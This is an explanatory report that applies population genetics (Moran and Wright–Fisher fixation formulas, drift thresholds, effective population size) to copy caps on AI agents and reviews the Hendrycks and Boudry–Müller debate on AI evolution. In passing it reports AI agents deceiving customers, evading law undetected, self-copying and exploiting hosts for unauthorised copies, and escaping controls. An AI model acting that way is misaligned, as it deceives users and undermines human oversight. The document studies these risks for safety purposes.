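# Random Drift and Selection in Small, Capped Populations of AI Agents

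## Why limits on AI copies raise a question from population genetics

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how inherited variants become more or less common in a population over generations. A variant's share of the population can change through selection, when its traits affect how many copies it leaves, or through drift, when chance determines which individuals leave copies. Drift is stronger in small populations. R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright gave it its first serious mathematical treatment in the 1920s and early 1930s. They had plants and animals in mind, but the mathematics applies to any population whose members differ, leave copies and pass on their differences.

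An AI model is a set of files, and whoever holds the files can start as many running copies, or instances, as the hardware allows. A variant is a version that differs from others in a way its copies inherit. A copy cap is a limit on how many copies of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) may exist or run at once. A cap might also affect value change, meaning change over time in the goals and preferences found in a population of AI agents, because small populations evolve differently from large ones. This matters only if AI agents evolve at all, and several authors have argued since 2023 that they do or soon will.

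### Natural selection among AI models

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in the population must differ (variation), some kinds must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in whatever made the parents succeed or fail (inheritance). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich take these conditions as the minimum in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025).

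A firm that sells by telephone could meet all three conditions within a month. Suppose it takes one base model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a narrower set of examples) in four different ways. It puts the four variants to work, keeps the one that closes the most sales, runs that one on every line, and builds the next month's four from it. Nobody at the firm has to be thinking about evolution for this to happen. If the chosen variant closed some of its sales by overstating what the product does, the next month's agents all start out inclined to overstate.

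Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development in general will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that the result could be catastrophic for people. He expects variation because companies, armies and private users will each want agents adapted to their own needs. His standard for inheritance is low because the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in frequency, requires only that each iteration resemble the last. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its makers reuse an older model's design and data. He expects the agents that work best to reproduce because people will copy and imitate them.

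The argument then rests on two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between states weakens safety measures and leaves the agents that spread best. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means that the behaviour spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. In this sense, a male lion is selfish when he kills a rival's cubs so that their mother will mate again sooner, and an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish too. Animals do evolve altruism, mainly towards kin and partners who can repay them, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect humans from more capable agents.

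Hendrycks uses an example about side-constraints to show how competition can lead to selfishness. One company instructs its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one instructs its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and also break the law, so it does better whenever breaking the law undetected gives an advantage. Other companies then copy the agent that does better. A careful developer cannot stop this alone, since other people's agents would outcompete the careful ones. It could also happen fast, because the speed of evolution depends on the length of a generation, and several AI generations might fit into minutes. Hendrycks calls the story hypothetical and allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition it depends on.

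### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper examines the conditions under which AI systems become able to evolve and the behaviour that would follow. It mainly distinguishes two scenarios by who controls copying. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria of success and decide what reproduces. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes. The three researchers based their expectations for ecosystems on decades of experiments with digital organisms, such as those in Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites that nobody had designed evolved there. According to the paper, selfish replication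 in such settings reliably produces cheating and deception, even in very simple systems.

They did not consider the breeder scenario safe either. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their ability to control the herd, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control. A partly effective control could be worse than it looks, because it selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, much as widespread use of antibiotics selects for resistant bacteria. The reproduction of AI systems must therefore stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The paper's proposals include gating replication and treating model variants as genetic material.

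### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks, and their answer also bears on the breeder scenario. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat natural selection as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how faithfully copies reproduce the original and how far success depends on an individual's own features. AI development looks atypical on many of these dimensions. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps and borrow freely across lineages, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people with foresight do the selecting.

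Dogs are the clearest example, as Boudry (2025) explains in *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post about the paper. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet most dogs are friendly, because breeders have removed aggressive animals from the breeding stock. Human control over reproduction defines domestication, and an animal that escapes this control is feral. By that test AI models are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 through competition in the wild. Developers and customers mostly want helpful and harmless models, and companies hurry to retrain the ones that misbehave. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

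Müller and his co-authors objected that the analogy presumes a single breeder. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and alter the model, so many different people influence which variants spread. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a later platform may select for engagement and a criminal for offensive power. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replied that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced the crop varieties of their day with no central programme, and varied human tastes make it less likely that every lineage will converge on one selfish type. Chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He also disputed the claim that current research is moving towards an ecosystem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the PNAS paper's examples,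 coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones leave more descendants. Boudry pointed out that "better" here means scoring higher on two sets of programming tasks that humans chose.

PNAS printed a short version of Boudry's criticism, and *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered it in July. Its best point is that as systems grow more complex, developers, in the role of breeders, will have to judge them by outward behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. The reply also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models exploited weaknesses in host machines to make unauthorised copies. It granted that none of this is evolution yet, but argued that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

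Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) answers the point about outward behaviour by arguing that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia, knowing nothing of genetics. This mostly concedes the point. A breeder who misjudged a puppy risked a bite, whereas the failures that worry Müller and his co-authors are rare and very large. Hendrycks had noticed the related difficulty that an agent can win customers by merely appearing useful. Selection by humans is therefore a weaker guarantee than the friendliness of dogs suggests, though it is still quite different from unrestricted competition. The two sides are closer on policy than their titles imply, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

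The exchange lacks measurable quantities. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complained that regulators cannot use the line between breeder and ecosystem until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. Population genetics has such quantities, but they can be used to answer a somewhat different question: how far a variant's traits determine its fate, whoever does the selecting.

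### Drift in a population of ten

Sometimes those traits don't affect which agents are shut down or copied. For example, a population might have ten agents, five of variant A and five of variant B, all equally good at their work. From time to time, one agent picked at random shuts down, and a copy of an agent picked at random from the ten (including the one being shut down) replaces it. When the split is even, half of all replacements leave it unchanged because the new agent is the same variant as the old one. A quarter replace a B with an A, and a quarter replace an A with a B.

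Suppose the split becomes six to four. The next replacement is as likely to make it seven to three as to restore five to five, with a 24% chance of each. The split therefore drifts at random until it reaches ten to nothing, which takes about 65 replacements on average. It stays there because no agent of the losing variant is left to copy. Biologists call this fixation. A and B started with equal chances of reaching it, but someone who saw only the ten survivors might well look for an advantage that never existed.

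If customers prefer A and the operator copies A more often for that reason, the process becomes selection, because the trait now helps determine which agents are copied. Philosophers of biology distinguish drift from selection in much the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* recounts, John Beatty described drift as indiscriminate sampling, like drawing coloured balls from an urn while blindfolded, and selection as discriminate sampling, like picking out the red ones. A large handful drawn blindfolded will roughly match the colours in the urn, but a small one may not. Roberta Millstein later defined drift causally, as a process in which heritable differences between individuals play no part in causing differences in their reproductive success.

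Her version settles a case that had troubled Beatty, in which the better variant loses through bad luck. Millstein counts this as selection with an unlikely outcome. In a real population, chance and advantage usually operate together, so the practical task is to find out how much of the change each accounts for. This report therefore uses "drift" for the part of the change that comes from chance in which agents are copied, and "selection" for the part that comes from their traits.

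Writers on AI also use "drift" more loosely, for any gradual departure from what the designers wanted. Hendrycks, for example, predicts that the least constrained systems will "drift the furthest away from their intended nature". He attributes this departure to selection, which makes it nearly the opposite of what geneticists mean by drift. "Value change" is the safer general term because it doesn't imply a particular cause.

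### What a cap might do

Limits on the numbers of evolving machines have been proposed before. *Robot Evolution* (2021), a paper on the ethics of robots that reproduce, proposed confining reproduction to one or a few centres. The operators could then keep count of the robots, restrict how many they made per day, test the offspring before release, and shut the whole process down. This proposal would control both which robots reproduce and how many there are, but a regulator could control either one alone. It could decide which variants may reproduce and let their numbers grow without limit. A copy cap by itself controls only the number. It could, for example, limit running copies to a thousand and leave the market to decide which thousand.

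The number of copies might still matter for values. Hendrycks's argument depends on selection being strong enough that a slightly more selfish agent reliably leaves more copies. Selection becomes less reliable as a population shrinks, because its strength relative to chance depends roughly on the population size multiplied by the size of the advantage. If someone imposed a very tight cap on AI agents that would otherwise evolve towards selfishness, the theory suggests that chance would begin to determine which variant takes over, and the pressure Hendrycks describes would weaken somewhat. This is an inference from population genetics. It isn't part of the dispute over breeders and ecosystems, and nothing in that dispute rules it out.

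Two questions remain. The first is whether a tight cap would replace selection with drift in the values of AI agents, which depends on how tight the cap is, what counts as the population, and how large the variants' selective advantages are. The second is whether this would make anyone safer. Drift favors neither selfish nor docile variants, and if Boudry and Friederich are right, selection by humans is what keeps AI systems docile now.

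## When chance outweighs selection

Both questions depend on how large an advantage must be to determine which variant takes over a population of a given size. In 1958, the statistician Patrick Moran proposed a simple model that gives an exact answer. The example of ten agents in the previous section follows this model.

### The Moran process

At each step of a Moran process, a copy of one individual replaces an individual in the population, so the population stays at N. The individual to be replaced is chosen at random, as it was among the ten agents, but a variant's advantage can now affect which individual is copied. The relative fitness r of a new variant is the probability that a given member of it is copied next, divided by the same probability for a member of the old variant. The advantage s is r − 1, so a variant with r = 1.01 has an advantage of 1%.

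Suppose a single agent of variant A, with r = 1.01, appears among nine agents of variant B. The A agent has a 1.01/10.01, or 10.09%, chance of being copied next, compared with 10% for an agent with no advantage. A gains a second agent if the A agent is copied and a B agent shuts down, which has a 9.08% chance of happening. A dies out if a B agent is copied and the A agent shuts down, which has an 8.99% chance. Otherwise the number of A agents stays the same. A is therefore 1.01 times as likely to gain an agent as to lose one, and this ratio is the same however many agents A has.

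*Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo, 2015) derives A's chance of fixation from this constant ratio. That chance is 0 when A has no agents and 1 when it has all N, so the N increments from adding one agent at a time add up to 1.

Each entry must also equal the average of A's chances one step later. This can hold only if the probability of gaining an agent, times the increment above, equals the probability of losing one, times the increment below. Gaining is r times as likely as losing, so each increment is the previous one divided by r. If the first increment is Φ, then

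Φ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1

The first increment is also A's chance of fixation when it starts with one agent, because the list begins at zero. Summing the series gives

Φ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^−N)

For a neutral variant, r is 1, so every increment is 1/N. A quicker way to get 1/N is to note that one of the N agents alive today will eventually be the ancestor of the whole population. If none has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

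### What a 1% advantage is worth

The formula gives these chances of fixation for a new variant that starts as a single individual.

| Relative fitness | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (neutral) | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| r = 1.01 | 0.105 | 0.016 | 0.0099 |
| r = 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.0058 | 0.0000004 |
| r = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The neutral row is the yardstick for the others, since it shows what luck achieves on its own.

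With a 1% advantage (r = 1.01) and N = 10, a variant has a 0.105 chance of taking over. If a thousand such variants each appeared in a separate population of ten, about 105 would take over, compared with about 100 if they had no advantage. Nobody could detect that difference from a handful of cases. In a population of 1,000, the variant's chance is lower, at 0.0099, but almost ten times that of a neutral variant. A small population therefore makes it easier for a given favoured variant to take over once it has appeared, but it does the same for nearly every other variant.

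In the row for r = 0.99, the variant leaves 1% fewer copies than its rival. It takes over a population of ten almost as often as a neutral variant does. In a population of 1,000, its chance of taking over is about one in 2.3 million, so selection almost always eliminates it.

Selection works well among ten individuals when copying rates differ by a factor of two. With r = 2, the increments in the derivation are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the first accounts for half of the total whether there are ten of them or a thousand. A variant that doubles its rate of copying therefore takes over the population half the time even at N = 10, five times as often as a neutral one. A variant that halves its rate (r = 0.5) has only about a one in a thousand chance of taking over at N = 10.

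Even a new variant that copies itself twice as fast as the others dies out half the time, because it starts as one individual, which can easily disappear before leaving any copies. In *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026) calculate this early risk for a related model in which the whole population is replaced at once. A new variant with a small advantage has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the population.

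### The threshold in N times s

When s is small, r^N is close to e^(Ns), where e is the constant 2.718…, and the formula simplifies to roughly

Φ ≈ s / (1 − e^−Ns)

Population size N and advantage s now matter mainly through their product, Ns. If Ns is positive but far below 1, the right-hand side is close to the neutral value, 1/N, so the variant is effectively neutral. If Ns is far above 1, e^−Ns is close to zero and the chance is close to s regardless of N, so selection dominates. When the advantage is negative, the same thresholds apply to the absolute value of Ns.

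The change from one regime to the other is gradual. A favoured variant does about 5% better than a neutral one at Ns = 0.1, 1.6 times as well at Ns = 1, and ten times as well at Ns = 10. The middle of this range, Ns = 1, corresponds to a population of about 100 for a 1% advantage, about ten for a 10% advantage, and one for a doubling, so no population cap could make a variant with a doubling advantage effectively neutral.

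Past the threshold, an advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over the population in proportion to Ns, while a disadvantage lowers it exponentially. A disadvantaged variant's chance is 0.58 times that of a neutral one at Ns = −1, but only 0.00045 times at Ns = −10. Shrinking a large population therefore weakens purifying selection, the removal of variants worse than the current one, much more than it hinders the spread of better ones.

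Geneticists use the product Ns to speed up simulations. Simulating a million fruit flies is slow, so they simulate a few thousand and multiply every selective advantage by the factor by which they cut the population. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth, 2026) traces the practice to the geneticist Alan Robertson, who saw that the pattern of change depends on Ns and that its timescale is proportional to N. Rescaling fails when it makes s too large. A disadvantage of 0.1 multiplied by a hundred becomes 10, which is meaningless because an individual cannot leave fewer than zero copies. A copy cap reduces N without rescaling s, so the small population does not behave like a scaled-down version of the large one.

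### Kimura's formula and the factors of 2 and 4

Most biologists use a different formula, which Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura derived by treating a variant's share of the population as a quantity that moves smoothly, like a particle diffusing through a liquid. Selection pushes the share x upwards by about s × x(1 − x) per generation. Drift jolts it at random in either direction, with a variance of x(1 − x)/N. Both expressions contain x(1 − x), so the push relative to the jolts is Ns at every share, which is another way to see why that product decides the matter. For a variant that starts as one individual, the chance of fixation comes to

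(1 − e^−2s) / (1 − e^−2Ns)

With a 1% advantage, this formula gives 0.109 at N = 10 and 0.0198 at N = 1,000, compared with 0.105 and 0.0099 for the Moran process. The values at N = 1,000 differ by a factor of 2, so readers may wonder which formula is right.

Each formula is right for its own way of replacing individuals. Kimura's formula approximates the Wright–Fisher model, in which a new generation replaces the whole old one and each new individual copies a parent drawn at random. An operator who restarted a whole fleet this way every month would be running a Wright–Fisher population. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, attribute the factor of 2 to the variance in the number of offspring, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce through luck alone. They also point out that the Moran formula is exact for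 its own model, while Kimura's strictly holds only for large populations and small advantages, so the Moran formula is safer for a cap of ten.

J. B. S. Haldane's rule of thumb covers both the Moran and Wright–Fisher models. In a large population, a variant with a small advantage s has a chance of taking over of about 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves the rule for a broad class of models with moderately strong selection. In a neutral Moran process, each agent is as likely to be shut down next as to be copied. Half of all agents therefore leave no copies, a quarter leave one, an eighth leave two, and so on. The variance is 2, so the chance is s. The Wright–Fisher variance is close to 1, so the chance is 2s. In the model of dividing bacteria in *Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium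 tuberculosis within patients*, every cell splits in two and half of the daughters survive. No cell can leave more than two descendants, so the variance is only a half and the chance is 4s.

Joshi and colleagues note that the 2 in the denominator of Kimura's formula becomes a 4 for diploid organisms, such as humans, because N individuals with two copies of each gene hold 2N copies in all. This 4 is unrelated to offspring numbers. Johri and colleagues use a 2 even for diploids because they define s as the advantage of carrying two copies of the new gene, which is twice the advantage of carrying one. An AI instance has one set of weights, so the version without the doubling is the natural one for AI agents.

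These factors of two or four in the threshold matter little if nobody knows s to within a factor of ten. The correction is much larger when a few individuals leave most of the copies, because the effective population size (the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one) can then be far below the actual number of individuals.

All of these formulas also assume that N stays constant while the variant spreads. Joshi and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the population grow or shrink with the new variant's share. A favoured variant that enlarged the population could have a much better chance of fixation than the standard formula predicts. Most of the gain came from growth while the variant was still rare and a little bad luck could eliminate it. A popular AI agent might have this effect in an uncapped market if its customers paid for more hardware to run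 more agents. A population already at its cap couldn't grow, so such a variant would lose this advantage, which the table doesn't account for.

### Nearly neutral evolution in nature

In the 1960s, biologists found more genetic variation within species, and a steadier build-up of differences between them, than selection seemed able to explain. Kimura proposed in 1968 that most of this variation was neutral and that drift determined which variants spread and which disappeared. *Molecular Population Genetics*, a 2017 review, calls this theory and Tomoko Ohta's later extension of it the paradigm of the field.

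In 1973, Ohta extended the neutral theory into the nearly neutral theory, which applies the threshold in Ns to living things. She argued that many new mutations are slightly harmful, with disadvantages close to 1 divided by the effective population size, so whether selection removes them depends on how large the population is. A mutation that reduces its carrier's offspring by 0.01% is effectively neutral in a population of a thousand, but selection will almost certainly eliminate it from a population of a million.

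According to the introduction to *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, selection decides a mutation's fate when the effective population size times the selection coefficient *s* is far above 10 in magnitude, drift decides it when the product is far below 1, and both matter in between. Small populations should therefore accumulate more harmful mutations, which biologists can check. The paper studies bacteria that live inside host cells and reports that drastic protein changes are more frequent across their whole genomes, as expected if purifying selection is weaker.

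The effect of population size is less clear in broader comparisons. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (2026) compared species by the proportion of their genetic variation that alters proteins. Purifying selection mostly removes variation of this kind, so a high proportion suggests that selection is ineffective. Across all the species, effective population size explained about 2% of the differences, which was not statistically significant. When the analysis accounted for how the species reproduce, the predicted relationship appeared and the model explained 26% of the differences. Asexual species had a higher proportion of protein-altering variation than sexual ones.

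Evidence from nature therefore supports the rule, but population size is not the only thing that sets the strength of selection, and other differences among species can hide its effect. The result for asexual species may be relevant to AI agents, which mostly reproduce by exact copying, but the match is imperfect because engineers also borrow between lineages.

### Why a cap does not slow neutral change

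It would be natural to expect fewer changes of any kind in a smaller population, since fewer individuals means fewer new variants. For neutral variants this is wrong. Let u be the probability that a new copy is a new neutral variant. In each generation, meaning N replacements, a population produces N × u of them on average, and each has a chance of 1/N of reaching fixation. The rate at which neutral variants replace one another is therefore

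N × u × 1/N = u

and N has dropped out. Johri and colleagues give the same result as the number of neutral fixations over a period of T generations, which is u × T at any population size.

Suppose that one copy in 200 differs from its parent in some way that has no effect on how often it is copied, such as a slight change in how the agent weighs honesty against tact. A population of ten produces one such variant every 20 generations, and one in ten of these takes over, so a takeover begins every 200 generations on average. A population of 1,000 produces five variants per generation, but only one in a thousand takes over, so a takeover also begins every 200 generations on average. If the average instance runs for a day in both populations, they change equally fast in calendar time.

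Capping the number of copies to keep values stable does not slow changes in values that have no effect on how often an agent is copied. This assumes that new variants arise at a constant rate per copy, which may be false where developers produce them deliberately.

The same multiplication works for variants that do affect copying. A cap that reduced the population from 1,000 to 10 would cut the rate at which variants with a 1% advantage take over to about a ninth, because fewer would arise and selection would help them little. It would raise the rate for variants with a 1% disadvantage more than 2,000-fold. For variants that copy twice as fast, the rate would fall a hundredfold, but only because a hundred times fewer would appear, and each would still have an even chance of taking over.

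Suppose two variants can each give rise to the other, equally often and rarely enough that each newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The Moran formula implies that the fitter variant displaces the other r^(N−1) times as often as the reverse. With a 1% advantage and N = 10, this ratio is 1.09, and the population consists of the fitter variant about 52% of the time over the long run. This share rises to 73% with N = 100 and above 99.99% with N = 1,000. If the fitter variant has a twofold advantage, even a population of ten consists of it 99.8% of the time. So if selfish agents left 1% more copies than unselfish ones, a cap of ten would make the two types almost equally likely to prevail, but if they left twice as many, the same cap would do little to prevent selfish agents from prevailing.

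Servajean and Bitbol found the same long-run tendency in models with many possible variants, where average fitness always rises with population size. They found short-run exceptions on "rugged" landscapes, in which a population can get stuck on a variant that is better than all its near neighbours but not the best available. They started populations from random points and recorded the fitness of the first such peak each one reached. In many of these landscapes, populations of intermediate size reached fitter first peaks, on average, than smaller or very large ones. Occasional steps downhill, which selection prevents in a large population, sometimes led to a higher peak. Reducing a population's size can therefore help it adapt at first, but it hinders adaptation on smooth landscapes and over long periods.

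### How long a takeover lasts

Population size strongly affects how long neutral takeovers take, but not how often they happen. Biologists usually measure what *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* (2014) calls the conditional fixation time, the average time a variant takes to spread from one individual to the whole population, counting only the variants that succeed. The unconditional time, which also counts the failures, is much shorter because most new variants disappear quickly. In a neutral Moran process with N = 1,000, a new variant takes over or dies out after about 7.5 generations on average, but the few that take over need about 1,000.

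In a Moran process, a successful neutral variant generally takes N − 1 generations, or about N, to spread through the whole population. In a population of ten, this takes nine generations. The time again differs between models because drift is slower when offspring number varies less. It is about 2N generations in the haploid Wright–Fisher model and 4N in the model of dividing bacteria. For diploids, Johri and colleagues give four times the effective population size.

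A strongly favoured variant spreads much faster than a neutral one because it grows exponentially while it is rare. In a large population, it takes roughly 2 ln N / s generations to reach fixation. *Mutation, drift and selection in single-driver hematologic malignancy* applies this approximation to mutant cells in human bone marrow. In a population of a million, a variant with a 1% advantage would need about 2,800 generations by this estimate, compared with a million for a neutral variant. The approximation is too crude for small populations. At N = 1,000, a direct calculation from the Moran process gives about 550 generations for a variant with a 1% advantage, a little over half the neutral time, and only about 20 for a variant that is copied at twice the rate.

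At N = 10 these differences mostly disappear. A variant with a 1% advantage takes about nine generations to take over, the same as a neutral one, and a variant that copies twice as fast takes about six. Speed is therefore poor evidence of selection in a tightly capped population. If each agent runs for about a day and a new variant spreads through all ten in about a week, an auditor could not conclude that selection had favoured it. In a population of a thousand, a takeover that quick would be very hard to explain by luck.

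A small population is also uniform most of the time. In the example with one new variant per 200 copies, takeovers in the population of ten occupy about nine of every 200 generations, and all ten agents belong to the same variant for most of the remaining time. In the population of 1,000, a takeover lasts longer than the average gap between takeovers, so old and new variants always run side by side. An operator of the larger population could compare these variants and might notice that some agents had changed. The operator of ten agents would usually have only one variant and would need records of earlier ones to see any change.

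## What counts as the population when agents are copies

In population genetics formulas, N is the number of individuals among which copying and replacement take place. A copy cap would probably limit the number of running instances, because an inspector can count those in a data centre. This number seldom equals N. A cap of 1,000 instances can mean an N of 1,000, 20 or one, depending on how operators start and replace their agents. Under some kinds of cap, no variant can displace another.

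### Instances, weights and lineages

What counts as one AI is less clear than what counts as one fruit fly. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, distinguishes the single conversation, the model (everything that runs on one set of weights, the numbers learned in training) and the model family, which keeps its name and character while its developer updates it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions a scheme with six options, including the instance, the weights and the lineage. Much of this literature is about where an AI's mind or identity lies. The narrower question for population genetics is what leaves copies that inherit its differences, and what those copies displace.

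Instances of one model can differ. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that simultaneous instances of the same persona, or character, can hold contradictory beliefs because no psychological connections link them. One customer may convince an instance that a product is faulty while another customer convinces a second instance that it works. If the operator starts the next instances from the original weights, they begin with neither belief. Lewontin's condition of inheritance then fails, so the order in which the two instances shut down does not affect later agents.

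Ten thousand such instances therefore share one inherited variant. The essay takes its title from Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees that grow from a single root system. A storm could fell half the trees at random, or only the tallest half, without changing the grove's genes, because drift and selection both require inherited differences and the trees have none.

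In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a figure that shows how far instances can outnumber variants. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, some 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any given moment in August. Neither this article nor Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which covers the same announcement, gives the number of different models the agents ran on. If all of them ran on one version of Claude and kept nothing from one task to the next, the 30,000 instances were a single variant. There may have been more variants, because Anthropic also has unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a co-founder who mentions benchmark scores for such models. Even so, there were probably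 far fewer distinct models than agents.

N is the number of units that copy and replace one another independently, which can differ from both the number of instances and the number of variants. Suppose a platform has places for 30,000 agents and offers two models. If the operator chose a model afresh for each place whenever an agent finished its work, N would be 30,000. A 1% advantage for one model would then make Ns 300, far above the threshold at which selection outweighs chance. Now suppose that ten teams each run 3,000 agents, that each team uses one model for all its agents, and that a team occasionally switches to the model another team is using. There are still 30,000 instances and two variants, but N is ten because only the teams copy one another. With the same 1% advantage, Ns is 0.1, and chance almost entirely determines which model spreads. If one manager chose the model for the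 whole platform, N would be one.

The set of weights is usually a better candidate for the individual than the instance, because developers copy, alter and retire weights. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), which studies what models do when they identify with different parts of themselves, notes that parameters can sit on many machines at once, so a self that consists of weights can have many copies, while an instance is always singular. In a census, one set of weights would count as many individuals if separate operators held copies of it and decided separately when to replace them.

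However, weights are an imperfect guide to values. *The Pando Problem* points out that the same weights can support quite different characters under different instructions, and that fine-tuning a different model could probably recreate a character fairly accurately. A set of values might then spread from model to model while the original weights disappear.

The third candidate is the lineage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article on which AI to hold responsible for a harm, describes a hypothetical agent that begins as "Claude 6.1" and over time receives updated weights, a modified system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and new conversations to work from. Someone counting sets of weights would record that a new variant had replaced an old one, while someone counting lineages would record no change. Lineages are the right unit for asking which developer's models will dominate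 the market, and since few developers compete at the frontier, N for that question is small with or without a cap. They are too coarse for studying value change, because a lineage can keep the same market share while its models' values change completely.

The instance count in a cap is less definite than it looks. *How to Count AIs* notes that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. If an operator always replaces the ensemble as a whole, the ensemble is the individual, and an inspector who counts its members will overstate N several times over. Unlike an extinct animal species, a model variant with no running instances may survive as a file on a disk, and an operator could then restart it years later. A cap on running copies can therefore lead to fixation among the agents at work without making it permanent.

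### What an instance can pass on

The instance becomes the right unit to count when it passes on something of its own to its copies. *How to Count AIs* lists the options for what to copy as the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the agent's entire conversation so far. Each option makes more of the agent heritable than the one before.

Suppose a support agent has kept notes for three weeks, and one note records that customers complain less when it doesn't mention the cancellation fee. The note is lost if the operator starts new agents from the weights alone, but if the operator clones the agent with its notes, the clones start out not mentioning the fee either. Agents with identical weights but different notes are then different variants, and a fleet of 1,000 agents copied this way is a population of 1,000. The same holds if the operator fine-tunes each agent on its own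 work and copies the altered weights.

Memory has the opposite effect when all the agents share it. If all 1,000 read and write one common file, a note by any of them changes all of them at once, leaving no variation for drift or selection to act on.

### Effective population size

Even when instances are the right individuals to count, their number can be a misleading N, because the formulas assume a particular amount of random variation in how many copies each instance leaves. Sewall Wright introduced the effective population size, Ne, in 1931 to deal with this problem. It is the size of an idealised population, normally a Wright–Fisher one, that would drift as fast as the real one.

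Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, worked out how the idea applies to things people learn from one another, such as pottery styles or skills. Cultural transmission resembles the copying of agents in that one individual can be the model for thousands. For a population of constant size in which each individual has one parent, they give

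Ne = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of copies that individuals leave. Unless N is very small, this is roughly N divided by the variance. The table applies it to 1,000 agents. In every row, traits have no influence on which agents leave copies.

| How the operator renews 1,000 agents | Variance | Ne |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent leaves exactly one copy | 0 | No drift |
| Each agent splits in two, and a random half of the results survive | 0.5 | 2,000 |
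| Each new agent copies a random parent (Wright–Fisher) | 1 | 1,000 |
| One random replacement at a time (Moran) | 2 | 500 |
| Each new agent copies one of 20 parents drawn by lot | 50 | 20 |
| All new agents copy one parent drawn by lot | 999 | 1 |

In the row with 20 parents, 980 of the 1,000 old agents leave no copies and 20 leave about 50 each, so the average is still one. The average squared number of copies is about 20 × 50² / 1,000, or 50. Subtracting the square of the average leaves a variance of 49, and the luck of which parent each new agent copies adds about one more. Dividing 999 by 50 gives an effective size of about 20, the number of parents. Deffner and colleagues describe the same pattern in culture. When everyone learns from a few role models, the number of role models sets the effective size.

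The effective population size, Ne, replaces the headcount, N, in the threshold for selection. In an ordinary Wright–Fisher population of 1,000, a new variant with a 1% advantage is almost 20 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. If the population is still 1,000 but the operator draws 20 parents by lot each generation, and the advantage makes new agents 1% more likely to copy a parent of that variant, the variant is only about 1.2 times as likely to take over as a neutral one.

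Ne can also exceed N, as the second row shows. Deffner and colleagues cite a survey of species in which the ratio of effective to actual size ranged from 0.19 in a pine to 3.69 in a mosquito. For humans, they give an effective size of around 10,000, compared with an actual population of almost 8 billion.

The variance in the formula should include only differences caused by chance. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 agents belong to variant A and 500 to variant B, and the operator prefers A so strongly that every A agent leaves two copies and every B agent leaves none. A takes over in one generation through selection alone. But the variance in copies is 1, so using it in the formula would give an effective size of about 1,000 and wrongly suggest that the population drifts like an ordinary Wright–Fisher population.

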